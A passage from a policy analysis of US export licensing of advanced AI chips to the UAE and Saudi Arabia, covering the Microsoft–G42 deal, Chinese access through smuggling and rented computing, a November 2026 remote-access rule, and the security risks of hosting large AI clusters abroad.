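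G42 documents provide some independent evidence of the licence requirements. Four researchers saw them for *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, an early 2025 CSIS study based on an October 2024 trip to the UAE. The requirements listed included inspections, computer security monitoring, record-keeping, Entity List restrictions and a duty to report violations to BIS. The researchers also toured a 21-megawatt data centre that G42 had built for Microsoft. They found its security consistent with ordinary commercial practice, but could not fully verify G42's claims and doubted that commercial standards would stop a determined state. The UAE government paid for travel and accommodation for some of the delegation, but not for the research or writing.

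Microsoft gave the size of its exports only in November 2025. It described itself as one of the few companies to have secured licences for the UAE under Biden, and said these had let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there, in a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. Middle East Online's *Microsoft announces $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE*, which carried a Reuters report, dated the approvals to 2024. Microsoft did not explain how it calculated the equivalents. If it used computing performance, they can be converted into H100s through the two chips' TPP, which is 4,992 for an A100 and 15,832 for an H100:

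21,500 × 4,992 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 6,800 H100 equivalents

The licensed chips were enough for a serious AI data centre, but far fewer than the companies planned for. Executives told CSIS researchers that G42 was building three more centres for Microsoft in the UAE, with room for about 80,000 to 90,000 H100s. The licensed chips came to about 8 per cent of that. The difference does not show how many chips officials refused, because G42 did not expect to open the two smaller centres until the end of 2025 or the largest until 2026.

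In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 A100 chips for Microsoft, nearly three times the Biden-era total. These were later-generation chips, and Microsoft said the licences were based on updated and stringent safeguards.

### Cerebras and the chips G42 used in America

G42 also bought from Cerebras, a California company that makes very large AI chips and competes with Nvidia. Cerebras had to disclose its export problems to investors when it prepared to sell shares in 2024. It reported in the risk factors section of its prospectus that G42 provided 83 per cent of its revenue in 2023 and 87 per cent in the first half of 2024.

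Cerebras held a BIS licence to export its CS-2 computers to G42 in the UAE. Yet every system G42 had bought or ordered was in the United States or going to a site there, so none needed an export licence. Cerebras told investors that export rules had not hurt its UAE business so far, but warned that licensing took time, that BIS might not act promptly and that licence conditions might be too burdensome. Companies routinely list such risks, and that section of its disclosure does not describe an actual delay to a Gulf licence.

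The prospectus also shows that the restriction on G42 was narrow. G42 could own and use a large AI system in California without a licence, but exporting the machines to the UAE required one. Axios reported that G42 was training Jais, its Arabic-English language model, in American data centres.

Cerebras's share sale was long delayed because the Treasury-led Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States was reviewing G42's $335 million investment in the company. The review was still under way in March 2025, according to CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as US national security review drags on* (2025). It concerned a foreign stake in an American chipmaker, so it isn't evidence that BIS was holding up chips.

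### Saudi Arabia's wait

Saudi buyers had no equivalent of the Microsoft deal, and much less is public about their licence applications. In September 2024 Semafor reported from an AI summit in Riyadh that the US government was considering letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to Saudi Arabia. One of its sources said the Saudi government expected H200s, then Nvidia's most advanced chips. Conference attendees, including some from the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), said Saudi Arabia was trying to meet American security demands as quickly as possible.

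Abdulrahman Tariq Habib, a deputy chief executive at SDAIA, said Saudi Arabia would get high-performance Nvidia chips "within the next year", according to Newsio's *Saudi Arabia expects to get access to Nvidia's high performance chips* (2024), a copy of a CNBC report. American officials made no such prediction in public. The Commerce Department told Semafor that it could not discuss specific licences, and that it and the State, Defense and Energy departments all took part in a rigorous process.

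Washington was also asking Saudi Arabia to choose between American and Chinese suppliers, though less explicitly than it asked G42. People with knowledge of Saudi policy told Semafor that the government had limited its involvement with Chinese companies but kept the option of returning to them if Washington cut it off. Around the time of Bloomberg's May report, the kingdom agreed on a research centre in Riyadh with the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. American officials therefore had a reason for caution, but no Saudi company is known to have offered them a package like the one from Microsoft and G42.

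Edward Byrne, the new president of King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, said the university would put American technology first and would end its ties with China if those ties jeopardised its access to American chips, according to GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China*. KAUST was waiting for the AI chips for its supercomputer, Shaheen III, whose conventional processors had been running since 2023.

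KAUST's *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East’s most powerful supercomputer* (2025) announced that the university had taken ownership of 2,800 Nvidia GH200s from the manufacturer, HPE, in October 2025, under BIS licence conditions. Each GH200 combines a conventional processor with an AI chip of the H100's generation. KAUST did not say when the licence was granted or when the chips reached Saudi Arabia, so it is unclear whether the Biden administration approved them. Either way, KAUST did not take ownership of the chips until about two years after the first part of the supercomputer started up, and they were not due to enter service until early 2026.

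| Buyer or user | Chips | What is public about the licence |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | Approved in 2024 |
| G42, buying from Cerebras | CS-2 computers, number unknown | In place by the 2024 prospectus |
| KAUST | 2,800 GH200s | In place by October 2025, start date unknown |
| Saudi government | H200s, number unknown | No confirmed approval under Biden |

### Obstruction, bargaining or no settled policy

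The buyers complained mainly that they could not find out what would satisfy Washington. Emirati officials told the CSIS researchers that they accepted the security case for the controls. They objected to the UAE's place in D:4, where, one official said, it was "grouped with our crazy neighbors", and to requirements that kept changing. A G42 executive complained that compliance costs were driving customers to competitors with looser rules. Smith asked for "clarity and consistency" in export controls in September 2024, the month Microsoft reportedly received its licence.

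Commerce responded publicly that careful review by several departments was how the system worked. That is a fair defence of checking an order from a company with G42's history in China, but it doesn't explain why officials were slowing large shipments without having decided what counted as large.

If Bloomberg's sources were right, officials slowed the licences deliberately. But there is little evidence that they meant to keep advanced chips out of the Gulf. They approved thousands of chips for Microsoft and gave Cerebras a licence to supply G42 directly. American cloud and AI companies told the CSIS researchers that the UAE would be attractive if licences "continue to be rapidly approved", which suggests that by late 2024 some American operators no longer found the process slow.

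The delays continued under the more sympathetic Trump administration. Trump announced large Gulf projects in May 2025, but the Commerce Department did not authorise sales to G42 and the Saudi company Humain until that November, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The department limited each company to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s; G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* attributes the slow pace to concerns across the bureaucracy, and reports that Commerce approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to keep its investment promises.

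For the UAE, bargaining is the best explanation of the outcome. Officials reportedly wanted a say in who ran and secured the sites, and the licence that followed was for a site that Microsoft operated under detailed access rules. However, the slowdown of May 2024 can't explain all the concessions. By February, G42 had promised to sell its Chinese holdings, and by April it had agreed to remove Huawei equipment. The licence requirement and earlier diplomatic pressure probably led to those commitments. The delay is more likely to have shaped the terms on which Microsoft received its chips.

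The administration was negotiating before it had settled its own policy. In October 2024, after the reported approval of Microsoft's licence, BIS introduced an advance-approval programme for data centres, and officials were still considering national caps. The unsettled policy was an even bigger problem for Saudi Arabia, which had been told less about what it would have to do to get approval and had no large American partner negotiating on its behalf.

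One Emirati official told CSIS researchers that American demands were clear for individual companies but not for the country as a whole. The government was therefore reluctant to cut more ties with China until Washington explained what the UAE would get in return.

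## Chinese access through Gulf companies and data centres

When American officials explained why they were wary of large Gulf orders, they usually talked about China. They feared that chips licensed for Abu Dhabi or Riyadh would end up serving a Chinese company or the Chinese military. This could happen in three ways:

- a buyer or middleman could ship the chips on to China (diversion)
- a Gulf data centre could keep the chips and rent them to a Chinese company over a network (remote access)
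- a Gulf company with Chinese partners, staff or equipment could pass on software, designs or know-how (technology transfer).

An export licence works well against diversion because it ties the chips to a named user and place. It can restrict remote access only through its conditions. It does little to stop technology transfer, since an engineer can hand over software without moving a chip. Officials can, however, refuse chips to a company they distrust.

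### Smuggled chips

Diversion starts with an ordinary purchase. A company orders servers, saying they are for its own data centre or customers. After they arrive, it sells them to another company, perhaps a shell with no other business, which ships them to China under a false customs description. The chipmaker may know only about the first sale.

Licensing makes the first sale harder, but after delivery, preventing smuggling depends on inspections and the operator's records. A reseller could lose a few servers without anyone noticing for months, whereas a big data centre that lost thousands of chips would be obviously short of computing power. Smuggling was therefore a better reason to check small orders from obscure resellers than to slow large ones. Officials reportedly slowed large orders in 2024.

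The most prominent suspected case involves Southeast Asia. The Singapore company Megaspeed International is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, under Biden, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. A month later Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents inspected the company with Singaporean police. Singapore's government has confirmed investigating possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. By November 2026 the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation, and the diversion was still an allegation.

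The public evidence of smuggling through the Gulf is much thinner. In January 2025 Reuters quoted an unnamed source who said that organised smuggling of AI chips to China had come out of Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE, but it gave no Emirati company, route or quantity. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) warned in a letter about G42 that American hardware was at "significant risk for diversion" to the company's Chinese affiliates, but did not describe any chip that had been diverted. There is even less public evidence of smuggling through Saudi Arabia than through the UAE.

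When the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the November 2026 rule, its licence requirement already covered Saudi Arabia and most buyers in the UAE. The rule added countries to that requirement, so the absence of Gulf countries from its five named diversion risks did not mean that the bureau had cleared Saudi Arabia or the UAE.

The old requirement may also have kept smugglers away from the Gulf, since a front company could avoid it by buying in Malaysia instead of Dubai. The few known cases there could mean that the control worked, or just that smugglers had easier options.

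### Rented computing

Chinese AI developers can use chips in the Gulf remotely, without smuggling them. A Gulf company buys the chips under a valid licence, installs them in a data centre and sells computing time. A Chinese developer opens an account, uploads its data and code, trains a model and downloads the result. This gives the developer most of the benefits of owning the chips, which stay in the data centre.

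BIS had long held that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that the EAR did not cover this service. It reaffirmed that position in 2014. The regulations control the movement of goods, software and technology, and a customer who only rents a processor receives none of these.

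Under the October 2023 rule, a Chinese company could still rent chips from an Emirati company without a licence for the rental itself. The rule's headquarters test, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig dates to November 2023, applied only to the company that received the chips.

Even the diffusion rule's conditions for approved data-centre operators, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, did not prohibit them from renting out infrastructure for inference, which means running a finished model rather than training a new one. The conditions would prohibit this only if the United States put equivalent restrictions on computing at home.

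If renting chips was not an export, a Chinese company could generally rent them in an American data centre too, which weakens the argument that Chinese access was a particular risk in the Gulf. The main difference was probably who owned the chips. US officials can demand records from an American cloud company and take it to court if it refuses. They would find it much harder to compel an Emirati company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser.

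Most public information about US concern over Chinese access to Gulf data centres is second-hand. *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report by Senate Banking Democrats on the Trump family's business with the UAE, quotes a press account of Sheikh Tahnoon's approach to the Biden White House for chips. According to that account, officials feared that China "might gain access to Emirati data centers" and speed up its work on AI-enhanced weapons. The CSIS researchers also warned that a country could keep its hardware secure and still let the computing power be used elsewhere. Neither passage names a Chinese company that had trained a model on chips in the Gulf.

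Licence conditions gave officials some control over renting out chips, even though renting did not itself require a licence. Microsoft's 2024 licence for the UAE and its contract with G42 both reportedly ruled out training for Chinese customers. A Malaysian operator that had bought its chips without a licence had made no such promise to BIS. On paper, a Chinese developer in 2024 would have found it harder to rent H100s from Microsoft in Abu Dhabi than from a local company in Kuala Lumpur.

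These conditions work only if the operator knows who its customers are. A Chinese developer could rent chips through a subsidiary or a reseller in another country, and the operator might see only a company name and a payment. Renting remotely is easier to arrange than smuggling, but a large training run occupies many chips for weeks, which should prompt the operator to ask questions. The operator can also cut the customer off at any time, whereas nobody can switch off a chip that has already been smuggled into China.

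### G42's Chinese partners

Most of the public case against the UAE is about G42. On 27 November 2023 the New York Times reported that Biden officials had pushed the company to cut ties with Huawei and other Chinese companies. Huawei, a telecommunications company under US sanctions, had supplied G42's technology infrastructure. The newspaper's sources were government officials speaking on background, according to Fortune (2023).

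The Decoder, a technology news site, drew on the same newspaper story. It wrote that officials feared advanced American technology could reach Chinese companies or the Chinese government through G42, and that Jake Sullivan had raised the company's Chinese links with Sheikh Tahnoon. Because both articles summarise that story, they don't corroborate each other.

The fullest public version of the accusation is a letter that Mike Gallagher, then the Republican chairman of the House China committee, sent to Gina Raimondo on 3 January 2024. He asked her to examine whether G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates belonged on the Entity List, and to explain by 2 February any decision to leave one off. Ten of the 13 had a Chinese city in their names.

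Gallagher's evidence began with G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, who had held senior posts at Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati company DarkMatter. According to the letter, DarkMatter develops spyware. Xiao had also been executive director of a subsidiary that Pegasus opened in Beijing. Gallagher accused this wider network of materially supporting the Chinese military and human rights abuses.

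The letter also described G42's active business relationships with Huawei and with the Chinese genetics company BGI, some of whose subsidiaries BIS had put on the Entity List in March 2023. Gallagher argued that G42 could give BGI the computing power to exploit genetic data it had collected from Americans. He also warned that Huawei might use partners such as G42 to obtain advanced hardware or access it remotely through cloud computing.

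The third part was about research. Xiao and the AI researcher Eric Xing both held leadership positions at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. According to the letter, the university had extensive ties to Chinese universities that the United States treats as military end users. Gallagher wanted BIS to investigate whether G42 and Xiao were using such partnerships to transfer technology illegally.

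The letter gives much stronger evidence of relationships than of transfers. It relies partly on press articles and partly on documents the committee reviewed, and its most worrying passages are about what G42 could do or what BIS should investigate. The committee's own summary, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), goes further in places, saying that a scientist linked to G42 "stole" American military-funded research. The letter says he worked on such research in California while taking part in a Chinese talent programme, and later set up a laboratory with the Chinese government. This account gives reason for suspicion but doesn't establish theft.

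Still, the links gave officials good reason for scrutiny. A company that used Huawei equipment and worked with BGI would deal with Chinese staff and have Chinese customers who might want its computing power. BIS could ask who would have access to a data centre full of H100s without believing every allegation. Adding G42 to the Entity List was harder to justify, because the letter showed no violation of export rules by the company. In July 2026 BIS put G42 on a list of approved buyers instead.

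G42's *Statement on the New York Times article*, which also answers the committee, "categorically" denies the allegations of connections to the Chinese government and its military-industrial complex. G42 said that partnerships with Chinese companies were normal for an international technology business, and that its strategy since 2022 had been to align fully with its American partners and not engage with Chinese companies.

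G42 may have decided in 2022 to move away from Chinese technology, but it took much longer to do so. The company held investments in Chinese technology companies until late 2023, and workers were still removing Huawei equipment from its data centres after that.

### What G42 gave up

In December 2023, days after the New York Times story, G42 announced that it would stop using Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," Xiao told the Financial Times (reported in Fortune, 2023). He presented the decision as a commercial choice forced by American concerns.

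A senior G42 representative told the CSIS researchers that the company had sold its stakes in three Chinese companies that November: TikTok's owner ByteDance, the server maker xFusion and the phone maker Honor. In February 2024, G42's $10 billion investment fund, 42X, told the Financial Times that it had sold all its investments in China.

G42 also told the researchers that it was scrapping between $1.7 billion and $2 billion worth of Chinese hardware, including Huawei's. One representative admitted that much of it had already lost a lot of its value, so the real cost was below those figures. Microsoft officials said their staff had visited G42's sites and watched workers remove and discard Huawei equipment. Microsoft had an interest in the deal's success, but an account based on what its staff saw is still better evidence than a promise.

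Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, said at a public event in June 2024 that Microsoft's partnership with G42 was a "positive development" because it had pushed Huawei out (Fortune, 2024).

The share sales are less convincing. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that G42's Chinese investments had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment company. Sheikh Tahnoon oversees both companies. The transfer helped a little to stop Chinese companies from having a shareholder with a large supply of American chips, but it did almost nothing to show that the people in charge of G42 no longer had a financial interest in Chinese technology.

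The CSIS researchers also had doubts because China had not complained publicly about the removal of its equipment, though it had retaliated against other countries for similar steps. They thought this might point to a quiet understanding between the two governments. That is possible, but China's silence is weak evidence for it, because China might have decided that a public quarrel would do it more harm than losing some old servers.

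Another concern was that G42 was only one Emirati company. The state-owned telecommunications group e& signed an agreement with Huawei in February 2024 to make its networks, including data centres, more energy-efficient. As of 2021, e& also owned 40 per cent of Khazna, the main developer of Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE. Officials therefore could not assume that the whole country had cut its Chinese ties because G42 had, although these facts do not show that Huawei could gain access to Microsoft's chips.

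An Emirati official told researchers that decoupling from China was necessary "in that isolated part of our economy" where the UAE worked with the United States on sensitive technology. The UAE government estimated that its non-oil trade with China came to $82 billion in 2023, and the country had no intention of giving up that trade.

### The report about Chinese missiles

A more serious allegation became public after Biden left office. On 25 October 2025 the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had obtained information in 2022 about technology that G42 had provided to Huawei. The newspaper's sources said China then used the technology to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. Some said it included software for optimising the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*.

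The newspaper could not establish whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use the technology, and the UAE may not have broken any law. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, urged the Trump administration to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE. However, its brief, *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), described G42's involvement as unconfirmed. In its statement on the committee's letter, G42 had already denied any connection with China's military-industrial complex.

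Some later accounts make the allegation sound firmer than it is. The Senate Banking Democrats wrote that intelligence officials had reportedly caught G42 providing American technology, but Middle East Eye and the think tank's brief describe technology that came from G42 without identifying it as American. The technology's origin matters because passing controlled American technology to Huawei without a licence would normally be illegal.

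If the intelligence was right, it is worse than anything in Gallagher's letter, because it describes an actual transfer with a military result, while the letter mostly describes opportunities for transfers. It would also help explain why officials pressed G42 so hard in 2023, since they would have known about the missiles for a year by then. Officials who knew of the intelligence debated what it should mean for cooperation with the UAE.

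But this was a transfer of software, and it happened before the Gulf chip controls existed, so a licence requirement for H100s would not have prevented it. It matters for chip exports because it would make G42 a less trustworthy owner of chips. The Biden administration seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, because it reportedly approved chips for a site that Microsoft operated and restricted who could enter.

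### Saudi Arabia's separate record

The Saudi evidence concerned a university, an investment fund and a cloud provider, each with its own links to China. Unlike the UAE evidence, it did not centre mainly on one company.

KAUST had close research ties with China. In 2023 its researchers helped to build AceGPT, an Arabic language model, with colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. That October the Financial Times reported that some people at KAUST feared such work could cost the university its access to American chips. Universities give accounts to visitors, students and outside collaborators, so a joint project could plausibly give a Chinese researcher unauthorised access to a Saudi supercomputer without anyone trying to evade the rules. AceGPT is poor evidence of a security breach, however, because its developers released the model openly.

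In 2024 Prosperity7, a venture fund belonging to the Saudi state oil company Aramco, joined a funding round of about $400 million for Zhipu AI, a Beijing company that develops large language models. BIS added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025. The investment showed that Saudi Arabia wanted a share in China's AI industry as well as America's, but a minority investment alone does not give a Chinese company access to Saudi chips.

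Huawei opened a group of cloud data centres in Riyadh in September 2023, a month before BIS extended the chip controls to Saudi Arabia. The centres offered Saudi customers an alternative to American cloud companies. They did not give Huawei access to Nvidia chips in data centres owned by others, although Saudi institutions that used both suppliers would have had to keep the two systems separate.

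Saudi officials and executives said they would choose the United States over China if they had to. In May 2024 Amit Midha, the chief executive of Alat, an electronics company owned by the Public Investment Fund, told Bloomberg that Alat would divest from China if its partnerships there became a problem for Washington. The president of KAUST made a similar promise about the university's Chinese ties. Both promises were weaker than what G42 had already done, because a buyer that promises to act only if Washington asks still has its Chinese partners when it applies for chips.

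None of these Saudi links has been reported to involve a transfer to the Chinese military like the one in the Financial Times story about G42. On the public evidence, Saudi Arabia gave officials less cause for alarm than the UAE, but it had also made fewer visible concessions. It had no equivalent of the Microsoft staff who watched the Huawei servers being removed. This may partly explain why Saudi buyers waited longer, although no official has said so publicly.

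### Licences for remote access from November 2026

On 19 November 2026 BIS closed part of the gap that the 2009 opinion had left. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau. "Significant" means a combined total processing performance of more than 12 million. In H100 equivalents:

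12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

The threshold is equivalent to about 95 standard servers of eight chips each, a small share of a modern AI data centre. The chips Microsoft had accumulated in the UAE under Biden had a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 107 million, roughly nine times the threshold.

But 758 H100s would still be enough for serious research and for running existing models, though not for producing a leading model in 2026. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, they would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, around seven times what OpenAI needed to train GPT-3, its leading language model of 2020.

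The rule also covers chips already installed. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting a significant amount to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a licence for the new use. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Officials will review applications case by case. Companies can't avoid the requirement by splitting a customer's work between buildings, because the rule adds up the computing in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as a whole.

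BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. A Chinese shopping company could therefore rent thousands of H100s in Riyadh to recommend products, but the rule would apply if it used them to train a general-purpose language model. Officials and operators will have to tell from outside which of these the customer is doing, and the customer could switch from one day to the next.

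Suppose a Saudi company has imported H100s under licence and a Chinese AI developer wants to use some of them in one data centre to train language models.

| Arrangement in Riyadh | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese developer buys 1,000 H100s of its own | Licence | Licence |
| The Saudi company rents it 1,000 H100s | No separate licence, but the chip licence could forbid it | Licence |
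| The Saudi company rents it 700 H100s | No separate licence, but the chip licence could forbid it | No licence under the new rule, but the chip licence could forbid it |

A developer might respond with the third arrangement, renting 700 H100s in Riyadh and another 700 from an unconnected company in Abu Dhabi. One very large training run would be difficult across the two sites, but the developer could do smaller ones at each. A developer could also hide behind a front company, since the rule depends on what the exporter or operator knows about the customer. However, BIS requires exporters and operators to investigate their customers' direct and indirect Chinese ownership.

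The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to prevent companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The Biden administration had the same worry about the Gulf. The Trump administration was much keener to sell chips there, but evidently came to share the general worry. The loophole existed, but the new rule doesn't show whether anyone was using it in the Gulf. The example in the news that week was again Megaspeed, which provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia.

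The rule also weakens one of the arguments for holding back Gulf orders. In 2024 officials could control renting only through the chip licences, which was a reason to settle the terms before approving a large order. Now BIS can require a licence for the rental itself, wherever the data centre is. The approved Emirati buyers that BIS exempted from chip licences in July 2026 probably still need a rental licence, because the exemption left the controls on prohibited end uses in place. If Core42 wanted to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer, it would presumably have to apply for a licence.

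The UAE now has more to lose if its companies break the rules, because in July 2026 it gained one of the most favourable positions in the US export control system. BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it might respond with import restrictions, new chip licence requirements or a lower status in that system.

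## Why the location of the largest AI clusters mattered

Apart from Gulf companies' dealings with China, the Biden administration also had reason to be cautious about where the largest AI clusters were built. A cluster is thousands of chips wired together to work as one machine, and training a leading AI model requires one. The host country's government has some power over who can access the cluster and what they do there, and a hostile neighbouring country may be able to destroy it.

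In the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that sending advanced models or the means to produce them abroad raises the risk of theft or diversion, even if the destination is "a U.S. ally with a robust export control system". It thought the risk might be greatest for the largest and newest models. BIS therefore wanted companies to store the most advanced American models abroad only under strict security, and to build the clusters that train them in places with a comparatively low risk of diversion or misuse.

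BIS accepted that American developers might need large clusters abroad to stay ahead, and it put no new limits on using a model over the internet. A hospital in Riyadh, for example, could keep using an American model that ran in Virginia.

In its fact sheet on the rule, the White House wrote that "it is essential that we do not offshore this critical technology" and referred to "keeping frontier training at home". On 14 January 2025, the day before the rule was published, Biden signed an executive order on building AI data centres in the United States, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The order's stated security reasons for building at home were to keep powerful systems away from adversaries and to avoid depending on other countries' infrastructure. It directed the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three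 sites each on federal land. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, according to the legal database CounselStack.

The United States had economic as well as security motives. Biden (2025), in *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership*, promised that America would not be "out-built". The explanation published with the statement called AI "too important to be offshored" in a paragraph about economic competitiveness. Part of the objection to Gulf clusters was therefore ordinary industrial policy, and would have applied to a cluster in any foreign country.

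None of these passages mentions the UAE or Saudi Arabia. When named officials spoke publicly about G42 in 2024, they talked about Huawei and the terms of Microsoft's deal, not about where large clusters should be located. A clearer official remark about location and the Gulf came after Biden left office. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* quotes an unnamed Trump administration official as indicating that the deal with G42 could put "the most powerful A.I. training facility in 2029" in the UAE instead of the United States.

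| Risk | In BIS's reasons for the rule | In the White House texts | Who applied it to the Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Yes, at length | Yes | Members of Congress, outside analysts |
| Host government's power over a site | Only as "misuse" | Partly, as dependence on foreign infrastructure | Outside analysts |
| Surveillance and repression | Yes, as a general danger of AI | Yes, about "countries of concern" | Outside analysts |
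| Dependence on foreign energy and capital | No | Partly, as dependence on foreign infrastructure | Outside analysts |

### Stealing a model

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the result of the training without paying for it. BIS added that a thief can more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping to make a biological weapon, for example. It gave the example of a terrorist organisation that obtains the weights once and keeps the model's full abilities permanently.

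The file is small enough to copy quickly. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second:

8,000 gigabits ÷ 10 gigabits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

Hackers can try to steal a model's weights from anywhere, so a data centre in Virginia is exposed too. A foreign site adds the risk from people in the host country. A technician might take a bribe, or the local intelligence service might tap a cable or open a server, and the local police would be unlikely to stop it. RAND, an American research organisation, argued in its report on securing model weights that adequate protection might soon need far more investment than companies were on course to make. This warning applied to AI developers in general, so keeping clusters in the United States did not by itself make them safe.

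A cluster's location also matters less for protecting ideas than for protecting model weights. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but RAND pointed out in a later report that knowledge of how to train a model is spread through code, documents and conversations. A spy can get that knowledge from an office in California, wherever the chips are.

BIS controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published them. Its restrictions on storing these weights depended more on who ran the data centre than on which country it was in. A request to send controlled weights to G42 would have faced a presumption of denial, but an American company could have kept them in its own Abu Dhabi data centre without a licence if it took certain security measures, which BIS gave companies until January 2026 to adopt.

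The same 10²⁶ line gives an idea of how big a cluster had to be before training there became a concern. Again assuming 40 per cent of an H100's peak 16-bit speed (989 trillion operations per second) and a run of 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), the number of H100s needed is:

10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,500

Training one of the most advanced AI models would have taken around 14 months on the chips that Microsoft accumulated in the UAE under Biden, which were equivalent to about 6,800 H100s. The three centres that G42 was building for Microsoft had room for at least 80,000 and, if filled, could have done it in about five weeks. The chips that officials approved in 2024 therefore did not make the UAE a practical place to train such models, but filling the planned centres would have.

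But weights can also be stolen from a small cluster. Any site that runs a model for customers needs a copy of its weights, and two standard H100 servers have enough memory for the one-terabyte model above. The risk of theft is therefore a good argument for guarding every site that holds valuable weights, but a weaker one for limiting how many chips a country may have.

### What a host government could do

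A data centre in Abu Dhabi uses Emirati electricity and is subject to Emirati law. The UAE government could order the operator to admit inspectors, refuse visas to its engineers, cut the power or, at the extreme, seize the building. BIS could then revoke the export licence, but that would not bring the chips back. Microsoft might win compensation from an arbitrator in London under its agreement with G42, but the arbitrator could not force the site to reopen.

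BIS hinted at this worry but did not state it. It had two criteria for a low-risk destination: the government had taken measures against diversion, and the country had a technology sector that would encourage companies to use advanced AI in the common interests of the United States and its partners. The second criterion is vague, but it goes beyond diversion to cover what a country's companies would do with a cluster.

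Outright seizure looks unlikely. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that nationalising data centres and combining their chips "would not be straightforward", and that spreading chips among several companies would reduce the risk. A government that seized a cluster would also lose access to next-generation chips, spare parts and technical support, while the machines it held lost value every year.

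A more realistic danger is that the host country could use the site to bargain with Washington. If an American developer relied on a Gulf site for its main model, Washington would have to consider that site in any dispute with the host, whether over arms sales, sanctions or China. Just Security predicted in 2026 that easier access to chips would increase the UAE's influence over American AI policy. War on the Rocks instead described Washington using data centres and cloud access to align Gulf partners with American security preferences, though it called this leverage fragile. Both accounts are plausible, because the Gulf needs American permission or goodwill for every new generation of chips, and an American company with billions of dollars in a finished building can't easily leave.

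A host country could also use the computing power for its own armed forces. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift* warned that large exports to Saudi Arabia and the UAE might complicate a nuclear agreement with Iran and conflict with the US legal duty to preserve Israel's military edge over its neighbours. It said these risks could be overcome, and questioned how well Biden's defensive approach had worked. These military risks concern the balance of power in the Middle East, so they apply much more to the Gulf than to most other Tier 2 countries.

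### Whether an American operator was enough

An American operator such as Microsoft helps most with everyday misuse. Microsoft's managers answer to American courts, and the company would lose a lot of business at home if it let a foreign government copy a customer's model.

Commercial security might not stop a determined host government, and Microsoft's staff in Abu Dhabi still live under Emirati law. The Emirati and Saudi governments have proposed "digital embassies", in which a foreign government or company keeps its data and systems under its own country's law. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, written in 2026 as war with Iran loomed, describes these as a way to deploy AI abroad securely. They could settle which court has authority over the data, but the host would still control the site's power supply and road access.

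LCRS Politica's *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* argues that approving only American-run sites would not solve the offshoring problem, because every developer would feel pressure to use cheap Gulf energy and capital if its competitors did. The article still favours letting American companies build some data centres there with local partners. BIS took a similar middle course in January 2025, when it offered American operators a fast route into the Gulf but limited the share of their computing power they could put in any one country.

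### Surveillance and repression

In the diffusion rule, BIS cited a US intelligence assessment that AI could assist human rights violations, for example through mass surveillance. The White House fact sheet said "countries of concern" were already using AI in this way. In the rule, that phrase means Macau and arms-embargoed countries such as China, not the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

Both Gulf states had records that gave reason for concern about supplying them with more powerful tools. According to CSIS, police in Abu Dhabi use a surveillance system called Falcon Eye, and police in Dubai use one called Oyoon. The systems use thousands of cameras to recognise faces and interpret behaviour, for purposes ranging from traffic offences to national security. The UAE punishes political dissent severely, and the same cameras can identify people at a meeting or a protest.

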